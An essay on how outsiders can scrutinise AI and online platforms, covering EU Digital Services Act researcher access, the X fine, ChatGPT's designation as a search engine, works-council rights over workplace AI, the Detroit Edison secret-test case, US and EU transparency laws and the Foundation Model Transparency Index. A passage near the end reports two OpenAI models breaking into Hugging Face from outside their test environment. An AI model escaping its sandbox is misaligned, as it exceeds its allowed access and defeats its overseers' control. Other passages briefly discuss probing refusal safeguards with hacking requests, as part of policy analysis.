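AlgorithmWatch's tests show the limits of studying a system from outside. Google had said that AI Overviews would not appear for news or political topics. In September 2025 AlgorithmWatch easily obtained them for searches about the German government, and several listed Olaf Scholz as chancellor months after he had left office. Later searches on political topics produced fewer overviews. AlgorithmWatch couldn't tell whether Google had responded to a complaint from it and other organisations or had changed the system for another reason. Google's internal records of changes might show why the number fell.

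Accounts differ on whether AlgorithmWatch has received the data. In early September, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) wrote in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that AlgorithmWatch was already using vetted-researcher access to investigate AI Overviews. Bruns's notes from twelve days later contradict this, and AlgorithmWatch's own announcements describe only a request. AlgorithmWatch sent the request to the German coordinator, but the Irish coordinator would have to approve it because Google has its European base in Dublin. The request was therefore probably still pending, and Vermeulen and Lemoine may have mistaken the application for an approval.

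### The fine on X

National coordinators handle the applications, but the Commission is responsible for making companies comply. It can fine a very large service up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. So far, the main test of whether it will fine a company over researchers' access has concerned public data.

On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million in its first decision that a company had breached the DSA. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen) lists three breaches: X's paid blue checkmarks deceived users, its advertising archive was inadequate, and it obstructed researchers who wanted public data. The obstruction accounted for €40 million of the fine. The Commission did not publish its reasoning at the time, but the Republican-led US House Judiciary Committee released a partly redacted text in January 2026 (Fabbri, 2026, *What the EU's X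 Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*).

*What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) analyses what the text means for researchers. For five months after paragraph 12 took effect, X had no defined process for assessing applications and approved none. In May 2024 it accepted 4.7% of applications. It mentioned only three employees working on them, all part time. X sometimes took more than a month to reply to applicants but gave them two weeks to answer its questions.

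The Commission rejected X's main reasons for turning researchers away. Under paragraph 12, a company cannot exclude researchers merely because they do not belong to an institution or live outside the EU. X had also argued that a project must be directly and exclusively about risks in the EU, and about how the platform works rather than what people do on it. The Commission decided that researchers may study users' behaviour, and may include other countries if this helps them understand a risk in the EU.

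X had steered rejected applicants towards paid access, and the Commission ruled that such charges unlawfully restrict research. The data X did offer researchers was equivalent to a service it sold to anyone for $5,000 a month or more, so it is hard to believe that the data was too sensitive for researchers.

The decision also protects scraping, the use of software to collect data from public web pages. X's terms of service cannot forbid eligible researchers from scraping, and they don't need X's permission first. X may still block a scraper it detects, in which case the researcher has to show that they are eligible. Collecting data independently lets researchers check whether the company's official data are complete.

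*What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026) describes an audit of the research tools that Meta and TikTok provide. The auditors ran fake accounts during the 2024 American and 2025 German elections, recorded everything that Instagram and TikTok showed those accounts, and then searched for the same posts through the research tools. Instagram's minimum follower counts alone excluded 49% of the posts shown to the accounts. TikTok's tool supplied 32 of the 186 pieces of information that TikTok's website sends to a user's browser. Most of the missing fields, such as moderation labels and signs that a post had been pushed down the feed, showed what the platforms had done.

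If the same system of accredited access were applied to AI, a developer could approve every researcher promptly and still provide logs that omit the most important entries. Researchers would need an independent record to check the logs against, which is harder to get for private conversations than for public posts.

In July 2026 the European Commission accepted X's plan to comply with the Digital Services Act. *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) lists X's promises: free access for eligible researchers, faster decisions, and terms that no longer forbid them to scrape public data. X has six months to carry out the plan, and an independent audit will follow. The board of national coordinators had judged the plan insufficient, mainly because of its audit measures. The Commission clarified several points before X went ahead.

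X and its owner, Elon Musk, have asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision, in the first challenge to a DSA enforcement action to reach that court. On 24 September 2026 the US government applied to join the case on their side, arguing that the Commission had extended its reach to companies outside its jurisdiction and ignored the legal separation between Musk's businesses (US Department of Justice, *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp*, 2026). The Commission replied that it was "ready to defend" the fine (BNN Bloomberg, *EU says 'ready to defend' X fine*, 2026).

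The American government's stated objections to European platform law have little to do with researchers, but they matter for AI because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are American. A legal right to access is much less useful to researchers if the Commission becomes reluctant to fine American companies.

### ChatGPT as a search engine

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. The DSA has no category for chatbots, but it defines a search engine broadly, as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites. ChatGPT's search function had 159.1 million users in the EU, more than three times the threshold. OpenAI's new duties, including those under Article 40, begin in January 2027.

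OpenAI could contest the designation in court, but Peers reports that Zalando, Amazon and the pornography site Stripchat all lost such challenges in the General Court, although Zalando and Amazon have appealed.

The designation would allow vetted researchers to ask how ChatGPT chooses and cites its sources, or what OpenAI found when it tested a change to its search function. Researchers without vetted status would have a right to data that are publicly accessible on ChatGPT. How this right applies to a chatbot is unclear, because a chatbot writes a new answer for each user and has no public feed to collect. The most useful interpretation would let eligible researchers send large numbers of questions automatically and keep the answers. The X decision suggests that, if the Commission accepts this interpretation, OpenAI could not use its terms of service to forbid the practice.

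Lawyers are unsure whether the designation covers plain chat, in which ChatGPT answers without searching the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine, who had argued since 2023 for treating ChatGPT as a search engine, set out both possibilities. The 159.1 million people are only those who used the search function. The Commission also designated Snapchat for its social network but not its messaging, which suggests it can regulate only part of a service. But the DSA requires a company to assess the risks of its service's "related systems", and the chat function may be one of them. The model's training and design also affect its search results.

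The broader interpretation, which includes conversations where ChatGPT doesn't search the web, seems better. People type into the same box either way and may not notice whether it has searched. A teenager who talks to it about suicide might never trigger a search, yet the DSA specifically mentions both minors and mental well-being. Excluding those conversations would prevent researchers from studying one of the risks that worry people most. Still, the law's wording doesn't settle the question, and OpenAI has an incentive to argue for the narrower interpretation.

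Article 40 might let a vetted researcher ask how often people using GPT-6 Astra in ChatGPT had tried to get help with hacking and how often the safeguards had stopped them, since public security is on the list of systemic risks. OpenAI might reply that detailed records would teach attackers how to get past its filters. The coordinator could then limit the request to totals or have the researcher work on a secure system. Hackers who reached the same model through a different OpenAI product might not appear in the data.

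Pre-release tests are a harder case. A researcher could argue that a new model is a new feature of ChatGPT, so the data the Commission lists include the results of its safety tests. This argument is reasonable, but no one has tried it. Even if it succeeded, the researcher would probably see the results months after the release. Article 40 also entitles researchers only to data, so they couldn't use it to run their own experiments on a version without safeguards. They would almost certainly fail to get the weights, because OpenAI could cite its trade secrets and the danger of theft.

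### Strengths and limits for AI

On paper, Article 40 makes scrutiny largely independent of the company. The coordinator chooses the researchers and decides what data they may see. The researchers set their own questions, which must concern systemic risk, and must publish their results free of charge. They don't have to please the company to get the next dataset, as they would under a voluntary scheme. This protects well against capture, but not completely, because the researchers' declaration of independence covers only interests relevant to the project. A university that takes the company's money for other work might still hesitate to embarrass it.

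The delay is a serious weakness. More than ten months after the portal opened, the procedure had apparently produced no data, so nobody knows how well the later steps work. Some of the delay is normal for a new system, but each approval also covers only one project and one company, so a team that wants to compare several platforms has to apply separately for each. For AI models, it would make more sense to approve a team once and let it request the same safety data for each new release, though the EU would probably have to amend the law.

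Article 40 also serves some members of the public better than others. A researcher could investigate harm to the subscriber in Berlin or, with more difficulty, to the hospital patient in Lisbon. The illustrator in Toronto and the neighbour of a data centre in Virginia are outside its scope, unless their experience helps to explain a risk in the EU. Even in Berlin and Lisbon, academics rather than the people affected choose the questions, partly based on what they can publish.

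Vetted researchers also depend on the Commission to act on what they find. AlgorithmWatch has complained that enforcement is too weak and wants more assurance that research will lead to action. It would help if the Commission had a published duty to respond to serious findings within a few months.

Researchers in the United Kingdom have less to rely on. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows ministers to create a right of access for research on online safety. But Gardener (2026), in *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*, reports that an independent taskforce found in September 2026 that researchers still faced significant barriers. Boutopoulou (2026), the taskforce report's lead author, points out in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* that X, then called Twitter, ended its free research access in 2023 and that Meta closed CrowdTangle,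 a widely used transparency tool, a year later. The British government expects Meta to extend new protections for American teenagers to the UK, and researchers would need data to find out whether they work. A British university can apply for non-public data under the DSA, but only to study risks in the EU. It could study how Instagram affects teenagers in Dublin, but could include teenagers in Belfast only if data about them helped to explain the risk in the EU.

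## What can unions and works councils find out about AI?

Trade unions and works councils can already ask an employer about the AI systems it uses. Employees elect a works council, whereas a trade union is a separate organisation that workers choose to join. Union members often sit on works councils. German works councils have had a legal right to see their employers' documents for decades, while vetted researchers were still waiting for their first data in the autumn of 2026. A German works council can also sometimes delay an AI system until the council gets acceptable terms.

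These rights vary in strength. A right to information lets representatives learn what the employer is doing or planning. A right to consultation lets them argue about the plan before the employer decides. Under co-determination, the employer can't go ahead without their agreement or a ruling that replaces it.

### German law

Suppose a private hospital in Hamburg wants its nurses to use an assistant, built on GPT-6 Astra, that drafts their notes and logs how long each nurse takes. The Works Constitution Act, available in English from the Federal Ministry of Justice, gives the hospital's works council all three kinds of rights.

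| Right | Sections | What the hospital has to do | What the works council can do if it refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 80 and 90 | Describe the planned system in good time and hand over the documents the council needs | Ask a labour court to order disclosure |
| Consultation | 90 | Discuss the effects on nurses' work early enough for objections to change the plan | Ask a labour court to order the talks |
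| Co-determination | 87 | Agree terms before introducing anything that can monitor nurses' behaviour or performance | Take the dispute to a conciliation committee, and ask a court to stop the system in the meantime |

Section 80 also lets the council find out what agency staff do at the hospital, for how long and under what contracts. If the documents aren't enough, the hospital normally has to provide knowledgeable staff to answer questions.

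Documents about an AI system are of little use to a works council that can't interpret them, so since 2021 section 80 has treated an outside expert as necessary whenever a council has to assess AI. The council doesn't have to prove that it needs help, but it still has to agree the details with the employer. Covington's *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026), a law firm's checklist for companies, explains that the employer pays. Other kinds of outside scrutiny could copy this arrangement, with the organisation under examination paying for an expert who advises the examiners.

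The strongest provision for AI is the rule in section 87 on devices that monitor employees. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #17* (2024), the Federal Labour Court applies it to any device objectively suitable for monitoring, whatever the employer intends. Most AI tools keep some record of who used them and how, so the rule gives works councils a say over many of them.

If the hospital and the council can't agree, either can go to a conciliation committee. Each side appoints the same number of members, and together they choose an independent chair. If they can't agree on one, a labour court appoints the chair. The chair votes only to break a tie. The committee's decision takes the place of an agreement, and the hospital pays for the proceedings.

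In a 2024 Hamburg case, a works council tested the limits of this right. The employer had directed its staff to use ChatGPT for work through a web browser, with private accounts. The works council asked the labour court to make the employer prohibit this, and lost. ChatGPT was not installed on the employer's systems, and the employer received no data on who used it, when or why. OpenAI might record those things, but the court decided that any resulting pressure on staff did not come from their employer. Freshfields expects a different result where the employer can see usage data or could get it from the provider by agreement. The imaginary hospital would therefore need its works council's consent.

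### Spain, Italy and the European Union

Spain has a simpler rule. Since 2021 its Workers' Statute has required companies to tell works councils the parameters, rules and instructions behind any algorithm or AI system that affects decisions about working conditions, hiring or keeping a job. It doesn't give the councils a veto over these systems. The rule came in with a law on food-delivery riders but applies in other industries too.

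A delivery company can comply fairly easily by listing the factors in its system, such as ratings and refused orders, and explaining how each affects a rider's chance of getting a shift. An assistant built on a large language model is harder to explain. Its parameters, in the technical sense, are billions of numbers. The employer usually doesn't have them, and a works council could learn almost nothing from them. The employer can hand over the written instructions it gives the model, but it can't say exactly why the model gave a particular answer.

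Italian law asks for more detail. Maraga (2025), in *Algorithmic transparency, union information rights and strategic litigation*, sets out the rules, which Italy adopted in 2022. An employer that uses a fully automated system to make decisions about workers or monitor them has to disclose:

- which parts of the job the system affects, and for what purpose
- how it works, the categories of data it uses and its main parameters
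- how people can check and correct its decisions, and who is responsible for its quality
- how accurate, robust and secure it is, how the employer measured this, and whether the measures themselves could discriminate

The employer has to give this information to the workers' representatives as well as to each worker, and announce changes at least 24 hours ahead. Where a workplace has no representatives, the employer has to give the information to the local branches of the main national unions, which may have no members there.

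Unions soon went to court over these rules, and in 2023 judges in Palermo and Turin ruled that failing to inform a union properly was anti-union conduct, for which Italy has a special court procedure. Informing the workers is no defence, because the union has its own right to be informed. But in the same year the government narrowed the law by adding the word "fully" before "automated". The Turin court limited the effect of this change by treating a system as fully automated even if a person plays an incidental part in its decisions. Without that reading, an employer could have avoided the rules by having a manager click "approve" on every recommendation.

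Maraga's main criticism is that Italian unions can demand information but not a meeting to discuss it. A union might learn that a scheduling system is inaccurate and still have no right to negotiate about it.

The EU's Platform Work Directive does provide for discussion, but only for people who work through apps such as Uber and Deliveroo, about 43 million in the EU. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) explain in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* that companies must consult workers' representatives before changing their automated systems. Representatives can also learn the systems' main parameters and their relative importance, and at least every two years they take part in an evaluation of how the systems' decisions affect workers. These evaluations could reveal problems that a list of parameters would not. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled that Deliveroo's system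 unlawfully reduced riders' access to shifts after they missed work, even if they had been ill or on strike.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Haász (2026) reports in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time. Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had adopted parts of it. Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, that had not published a draft by the day before the deadline. Unions also warn that some governments plan to weaken existing labour laws, according to Stawiska (2026) in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*.

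The EU's AI Act covers more employers but gives representatives less. Employers must inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system at work. High-risk systems include those that sort job applications, allocate tasks according to behaviour or personal traits, evaluate staff, or help decide on promotion and dismissal. The duty was due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for such systems until December 2027 at the latest. A delay would make little difference to works councils in Germany, which can already demand more under national law. Maraga thinks Italy's existing rules also cover this duty.

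### Detroit Edison and the secret tests

American unions have no general right to information about AI. But an employer's duty to bargain in good faith requires it to supply information that the union needs to bargain or to handle members' complaints. Courts that cite the U.S. Supreme Court's *Detroit Edison Co. v. Nat'l Labor Relations Bd* (1979) have described the threshold for relevance as low, and the union doesn't have to point to a particular dispute. The case itself is about the limits of this right, and it involves a problem that AI developers also face today, which is how to let critics examine a test without leaking the questions.

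In 1971 Detroit Edison, a power company in Michigan, invited workers at its Monroe plant to apply for six jobs looking after its instruments. Ten applied, and all of them scored below the company's pass mark of 10.3 on a set of aptitude tests. The company filled the jobs with people from outside the group the union represented there. The union's contract required the company to promote by seniority unless the candidates' abilities differed significantly. The union filed a complaint, took it to arbitration, and asked for the tests, the answer sheets and each applicant's score.

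The company refused. Future applicants who saw the questions could prepare for them, which would make tests that had taken years to develop useless. The company had also promised applicants that their scores would stay confidential, and it presented evidence that some low scorers had left after other employees harassed them.

Detroit Edison did give the union other material, including studies of how well the tests predicted performance, an outside consultant's report, the scoring method and the scores without names. Its lawyer told the U.S. Supreme Court that it had also supplied 146 sample questions similar to the real ones. The company offered to release the score of anyone who consented and, according to the appeals court's earlier opinion in *N.L.R.B. v. Detroit Edison Co*, to let the union's representative take the test. It also offered to show the real tests to an industrial psychologist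 of the union's choice, but the union declined because it did not think it should have to hire an outsider for ordinary union work.

The National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces labour law, ordered the company to give everything directly to the union, which was not to copy the tests or show them to employees. The Sixth Circuit appeals court upheld the order, but the U.S. Supreme Court overturned the ruling in 1979. By five votes to four, the Supreme Court found that the restrictions on the union did not adequately protect the tests. The union had not been a party to the appeals court case, so a judge might have been unable to punish the union for breaking the restrictions. By six votes to three, the Court also allowed the company to require applicants' consent before releasing their scores with names. It rejected the idea that a union's interest in relevant information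 must always outweigh every other interest. In *National Labor Relations Board v. Detroit Edison Company*, the Sixth Circuit then withdrew its support for handing the tests directly to the union.

Justice Byron White dissented. The union had dealt with the company since about 1943, and he thought it would not risk that relationship by leaking the tests. He objected that a compulsory psychologist would take over part of the union's job, and that the expense might discourage unions from asking for information at all. He also thought that unions needed scores linked to names to look for patterns of bias.

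AI tests depend on secrecy for much the same reason as the aptitude tests did. OpenAI, for example, worried that Astra might have seen ExploitBench's material in training. Detroit Edison's rejected offer is a good solution for AI. The people scrutinizing a system would choose a specialist, who would see the real questions under a duty of secrecy and report back. This is safer than disclosing the questions widely and more independent than letting the developer choose the specialist. White was right about the expense, but the German rule that the employer pays would deal with it.

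The arbitration also showed how much outsiders can learn without seeing the test questions. The arbitrator decided the union's complaint while the legal dispute continued. He or she concluded from the company's statistics that the tests were valid but the pass mark was too high, since it excluded some people who would probably have done the job well. Three applicants with scores between 9.3 and 10.3 got another chance, and one was promoted. Outsiders could likewise use a developer's overall test results to challenge the level at which it considers a model too dangerous to release. They would still need a specialist to check that the results were accurate, and for an AI model the specialist would have to run the tests as well as read them.

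### How far representatives use these rights

Unions have made only modest use of their rights so far. UNI Europa, which represents more than 7 million workers, has counted 23 agreements across Europe that mention algorithmic management, meaning software that does some of a manager's work. Desmarais reports this figure in *1 in 4 European workplaces make decisions with algorithms and AI*, along with an estimate that a quarter of Europe's workplaces use such software. Some of the agreements may do little more than mention the subject.

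A shortage of expertise explains much of this. Tea Jarc of the European Trade Union Confederation told Desmarais that many unions lack the expertise or capacity to deal with the subject. The unions that have succeeded, such as Spain's two largest and Denmark's 3F, called in outside experts and could afford them. Jarc suggests sharing experts across borders. She also called enforcement of the agreements "very low", because it often depends on individual employees asking their managers for information.

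Surveys suggest that many employers tell their workers very little. The European Parliament's *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) cites one in which fewer than half of workers said their employer had informed them about its use of digital technologies, and only 18% had received a detailed explanation. More than half of employers and managers said they had informed their staff, but some may have counted a brief notice as enough.

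TransFormWork 2's *Final Comparative Report*, a joint study by unions and employers in seven EU countries, also found too little transparency, too little consultation and gaps in skills. Employers helped write the report, so its criticism carries more weight than the same complaint from a union alone. It found better practice in some places, including collective agreements in Italy.

Germany's technology industry should be favourable to works councils, because they have strong legal rights and many employees understand software. *Building Worker Voice and Power in AI Decisions* (2026) compares how works councils in three German information and communications technology companies tried to influence the adoption of AI tools. Even a great success there would be hard to repeat in a Romanian warehouse, where representatives may have no expert to advise them and no veto.

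### What the employer doesn't know

An employer can share only the information it has. The Hamburg hospital could describe what its assistant does, who sees the logs and what instructions it gives the model. It couldn't say how Astra behaved in OpenAI's sabotage tests beyond what OpenAI has published. The hospital's nurses have no legal relationship with OpenAI. Some managers also worry that they don't understand the systems they use. In an OECD survey that the European Parliament cites, 27% of managers were concerned that they couldn't follow the logic of algorithmic decisions or recommendations.

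The Hamburg ruling on ChatGPT makes this problem worse, because the works council lost partly because the employer knew so little. A company could avoid co-determination by telling staff to use private accounts. That would be bad for everyone else, and perhaps for the company too, since it would have less control over what its employees typed into the system.

Works councils have some indirect power over developers. The hospital's council could withhold consent until OpenAI explained in writing what it records about each nurse and how long it keeps the data. One hospital might not persuade OpenAI, but if hundreds of works councils asked the same questions, the company would have a good commercial reason to prepare answers. Unions could help by drafting a standard list of questions.

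This would work best for questions about monitoring, working practices and employees' health. A works council has no right to reject the assistant on the grounds that criminals might use the same model to attack another hospital. That risk arises from OpenAI's decision to release the model, and remains whether or not nurses in Hamburg use the assistant.

### Organised staff inside AI companies

The developers' own employees are much closer to the evidence. They may have run the safety tests, read the logs or warned a manager about a problem. The union officials and experts they call in are usually outsiders, unlike the employees themselves.

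A works council at a developer's German office would have the same rights as the one at the hospital. Developers' staff often use new models at work before release, so the council could ask what an unreleased model does there and whether it monitors staff. Few outsiders learn about this stage. But the council could demand only the information it needed to protect employees, which would not normally include the results of hacking tests. An American union would face a similar limit, because its request would have to relate to pay, working conditions or a member's complaint.

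Some staff have organised over how their company's work affects other people. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that about 300 of Google DeepMind's London employees had sought to join the Communication Workers Union, partly because of concerns about defence contracts and Google's links with Israel. A recognised union could raise such matters with management, but British law would not give it a general right to see the contracts.

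Contract workers are in a weaker position. Wired reported in September 2025 that more than 200 people who evaluated and improved Google's AI products had lost their jobs at the contractor GlobalLogic and its suppliers, during a dispute over pay and conditions. Such workers may notice faults in a model's answers before anyone else, but they can't easily complain if their employer can replace them within days.

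Whistleblowers can disclose information that a union has no right to request. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of the most advanced models to punish certain employees for reporting a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to a manager. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and keep the person who used it informed. The special protection covers only employees responsible for managing the risk of serious safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who found the same evidence might not qualify. A federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 proposed wider protection, including for contractors.

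In November 2025 the EU's AI Office opened a confidential channel for reporting breaches of the AI Act. National protection for whistleblowers has taken longer. Simet and Bacciarelli mention that the Court of Justice fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for adopting the EU's whistleblower rules late.

Workers' representatives can ask for documents that nobody has volunteered, and can keep asking after a colleague leaves. Whistleblowing, by contrast, depends on one person seeing the right document and being willing to risk their career. AI companies would be easier to scrutinise if staff could combine the two. For example, an employee could take a safety concern to an elected representative, who could pass it to a regulator without naming the employee.

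### Whether unions speak for the public

Unions have a better claim to speak for ordinary people than most organisations that comment on AI, because they have millions of members and elected leaders, and they deal with people who have to follow an AI system's instructions every day. Many risks to workers are also risks to others. For example, when a nurse has too little time to correct an AI assistant's notes, both the nurse and the patient whose notes are wrong have reason to complain.

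But a union's first duty is to its members, and a works council's is to the employees who elect it. In Germany, a neutral conciliation committee settles disputes between works councils and employers. The law requires it to consider the interests of the establishment and its employees, but doesn't mention patients. If the hospital offered the nurses a pay rise and a promise never to use the logs against them, their representatives could reasonably accept an assistant that made more mistakes.

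The conflict would be sharper inside an AI company, where staff may own shares and their jobs may depend on the next release. Their representatives could be excellent at finding out whether managers had ignored a warning but still be poor judges of whether the public should accept the remaining risk. Under the all-affected principle, the hospital patient in Lisbon should also have some influence on that judgement, and a union of engineers in San Francisco has no mandate to represent the patient.

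### Employers' objections

Employers' most common complaint is delay. Covington warns that conciliation can substantially delay an AI project and that a court may suspend a system already in use. If the employer goes ahead without the required consent, employees may not have to follow instructions based on the system. Germany's governing coalition wants to make it easier and faster for employers to introduce AI. It expects employers' associations and unions to draft proposals, which may include changes to the works constitution law.

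The complaint is partly justified, particularly for small firms without a legal department. But employers cause some of the delay themselves. The law requires them to inform the works council at the planning stage, so a company that first mentions a system a week before launch is responsible if the council's questions hold it up. Firms can also set up a standing conciliation committee so that they don't have to find members and a chair for every dispute.

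A more serious difficulty is that a new model may replace the old one soon after the talks end, a problem citizen panels also face. The hospital and its council could agree rules for a whole type of tool, such as a ban on using its logs to discipline nurses, and reopen the talks only when a new version could do something significantly different. A delay at one hospital also does society much less harm than a delay to the model's release, because everyone else can keep using the model.

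Employers also worry about secrecy, as Detroit Edison did. In Germany, members of a works council may not disclose or exploit trade secrets that the employer has expressly marked as confidential, even after they leave the council, and the same duty covers their experts. This duty is a good answer to an employer that refuses to share anything, although representatives can still leak by accident. But it limits what the public can learn. If the expert found a weakness in the assistant that the hospital's supplier regarded as a trade secret, the council could use the finding in negotiations, but it couldn't simply publish it to warn nurses and patients at other hospitals.

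## What does open publication let anyone check?

Readers of published material don't have to keep what they learn to themselves, whereas works councils, vetted researchers and citizen panels may have to keep part of it confidential. Whatever a developer publishes is available to a nurse in Hamburg, a journalist in Nairobi and a rival company at the same time, which is what Bentham wanted for the proceedings of parliaments. Nobody selects the readers, so nobody can fill the audience with friends, but the developer usually decides what they get to read.

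### Documents, test results, products and weights

Companies use the word "open" for four different things, which allow different checks.

| What is open | What a stranger can check | What a stranger has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Documents, such as safety frameworks, system cards and incident reports | Whether the company published what it promised, whether its documents contradict each other, and what it has changed | Whether the documents are true and complete |
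| Test results | Whether the conclusions follow from the figures and, if the questions and code are public too, whether the test gives the same result again | Whether the company reported all its tests and kept the questions out of the training data |
| The running product | How it answers a particular request today | What the filters hide, what other people use it for, and whether it will be the same tomorrow |
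| Weights | What the model can do without safeguards, and how further training changes it | What data it learned from, and who is using it now |

System cards combine documents and test results. They grew out of the one- or two-page "model cards" that the computer scientist Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 had about 120 pages.

A missing model card is easy to notice. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and took about three weeks to publish its model card. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused the company of breaking a promise it had made at an international AI summit.

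Checking the claims in a card is harder. Suppose someone doubts OpenAI's figure that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, and sends it 50 similar requests. If the figure is right, about four should get past the model's own refusals. But further filters would stop most of those four, and the tester might not be able to tell a filter from a refusal. Repeated successful attacks would show that the safeguards can be bypassed, but repeated failures would show very little, because a more skilled attacker might still succeed.

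### What the law makes companies publish

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers with over $500 million in annual revenue that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations to publish two kinds of document. The first is a framework that explains how the company sets its danger thresholds, chooses safeguards, uses outside examiners and protects unreleased weights. If the company changes its framework significantly, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The second is a report on each new model, which can be part of a system card. It summarises the company's assessment of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outsiders took part.

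New York's governor signed the final version of the state's RAISE Act in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that much of the act's text comes from the California law. The main difference for readers is that the New York law requires the framework to describe the company's methods "in detail". A new office in the state's financial regulator can make further rules.

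The European Union has a voluntary code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models and requires a summary of training data for nearly all general-purpose models.

| Rule | What the company publishes | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A safety framework, and a report on each new model | Whatever it must remove to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey other laws |
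| New York's RAISE Act | The same, with a more detailed framework | The same |
| EU code of practice | Summaries of its framework and model reports, where these help to assess or reduce systemic risk | Details that would weaken safeguards, and sensitive commercial information |
| EU training-data summary | The main sources of data, including the top 10% of the internet domains it scraped | The names of some private datasets, and technical detail |

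Under both American laws, a company that blacks out a passage has to describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the original for five years. This is a good rule because a regulator can later compare the two versions. The EU code's publication clause, which *AI Act Documents* reproduces, doesn't require a similar explanation.

The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) also exempts a company from publishing a summary for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. To qualify, the company must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, the model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks apart from minor gains, and there must be no known difference that would materially increase the risk. This saves paperwork on small updates, but the company makes the comparison itself, and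 a reader who finds no summary can't tell whether the exemption applies.

Incident reports mostly stay out of public view. Developers must report a critical safety incident to California officials within 15 days and, from January, to New York officials within 72 hours. Both states exempt these reports from their public-records laws. The public will get a yearly summary without names, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York.

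The attack on the Lisbon hospital would probably not appear in either summary. Both laws define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight, and criminals were directing this one. The EU code covers more, requiring companies that have signed it to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days and serious harm to someone's health within 15 days. Those reports go to the EU's AI Office and national authorities, so the patient still wouldn't see them.

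Officials may not be the first to hear of an incident either. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face from outside their test environment. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post.

The training-data summary is more useful to ordinary people. The illustrator in Toronto could look for the websites that host her drawings. A large portfolio site might well be in the top 10% of domains by amount scraped, but her own small site probably wouldn't be. Some private datasets are named only if their use is already publicly known, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The European Commission's *Explanatory notice and template for the public summary of training content* says that the summary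 should be broad in scope and need not be technically detailed. Its *General FAQ* says that companies must publish a summary when they release a model, but have until August 2027 for models that were on the market before August 2025.

The penalties differ widely. In the EU, a company that fails to publish its training-data summary risks a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office has had the power to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026 and sent its first requests for information three weeks later. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company it covers. New York's maximum rises to $3 million for repeat offences.

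Still, the American laws help outsiders, because a large developer that breaks its own published framework also breaks the law. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of doing this with GPT-5.3-Codex. The group had compared the framework with the model's system card, which anyone could have done, and found no sign of safeguards that the framework seemed to require. OpenAI told Fortune that the framework required them only when a model could also work independently for long periods. Only California's attorney general can take such a case to court.

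### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measures how much companies publish when they have a choice. It scores 13 companies on 100 questions, with one point for each adequate disclosure. (A foundation model is a large model that people can adapt to many tasks.) Thirty-four questions are about what went into the model, such as data, labour and computing power, 30 are about the model itself, including its tests and release, and 36 are about its use and effects. Seven companies wrote reports for the index. The researchers collected the information on the other six, including Anthropic, from public sources.

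The average score was 40.69 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 in the first edition in 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that such companies want to avoid a bad ranking but gain little from a very good one.

The fall since 2024 is partly due to changes in measurement. The researchers changed many of the questions and added four companies that scored below the average, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI. But the added companies don't explain the whole fall, because Meta lost 29 points, OpenAI 14, Google 6, Anthropic 5 and Amazon 2. Some companies also stopped disclosing certain information. AI21 Labs, for example, published the computing power, energy and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025.

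Companies were most secretive about training data, computing power, how people use their models, and the effects of that use. The *OpenAI Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, gives the details for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. On the 29 questions about data and computing power, OpenAI earned one point, for naming its web crawler and explaining how site owners can block it. Most of the other entries read "Not disclosed".

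No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests. Without that information, Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench is hard to interpret, and readers of a system card cannot work out the overlap themselves.

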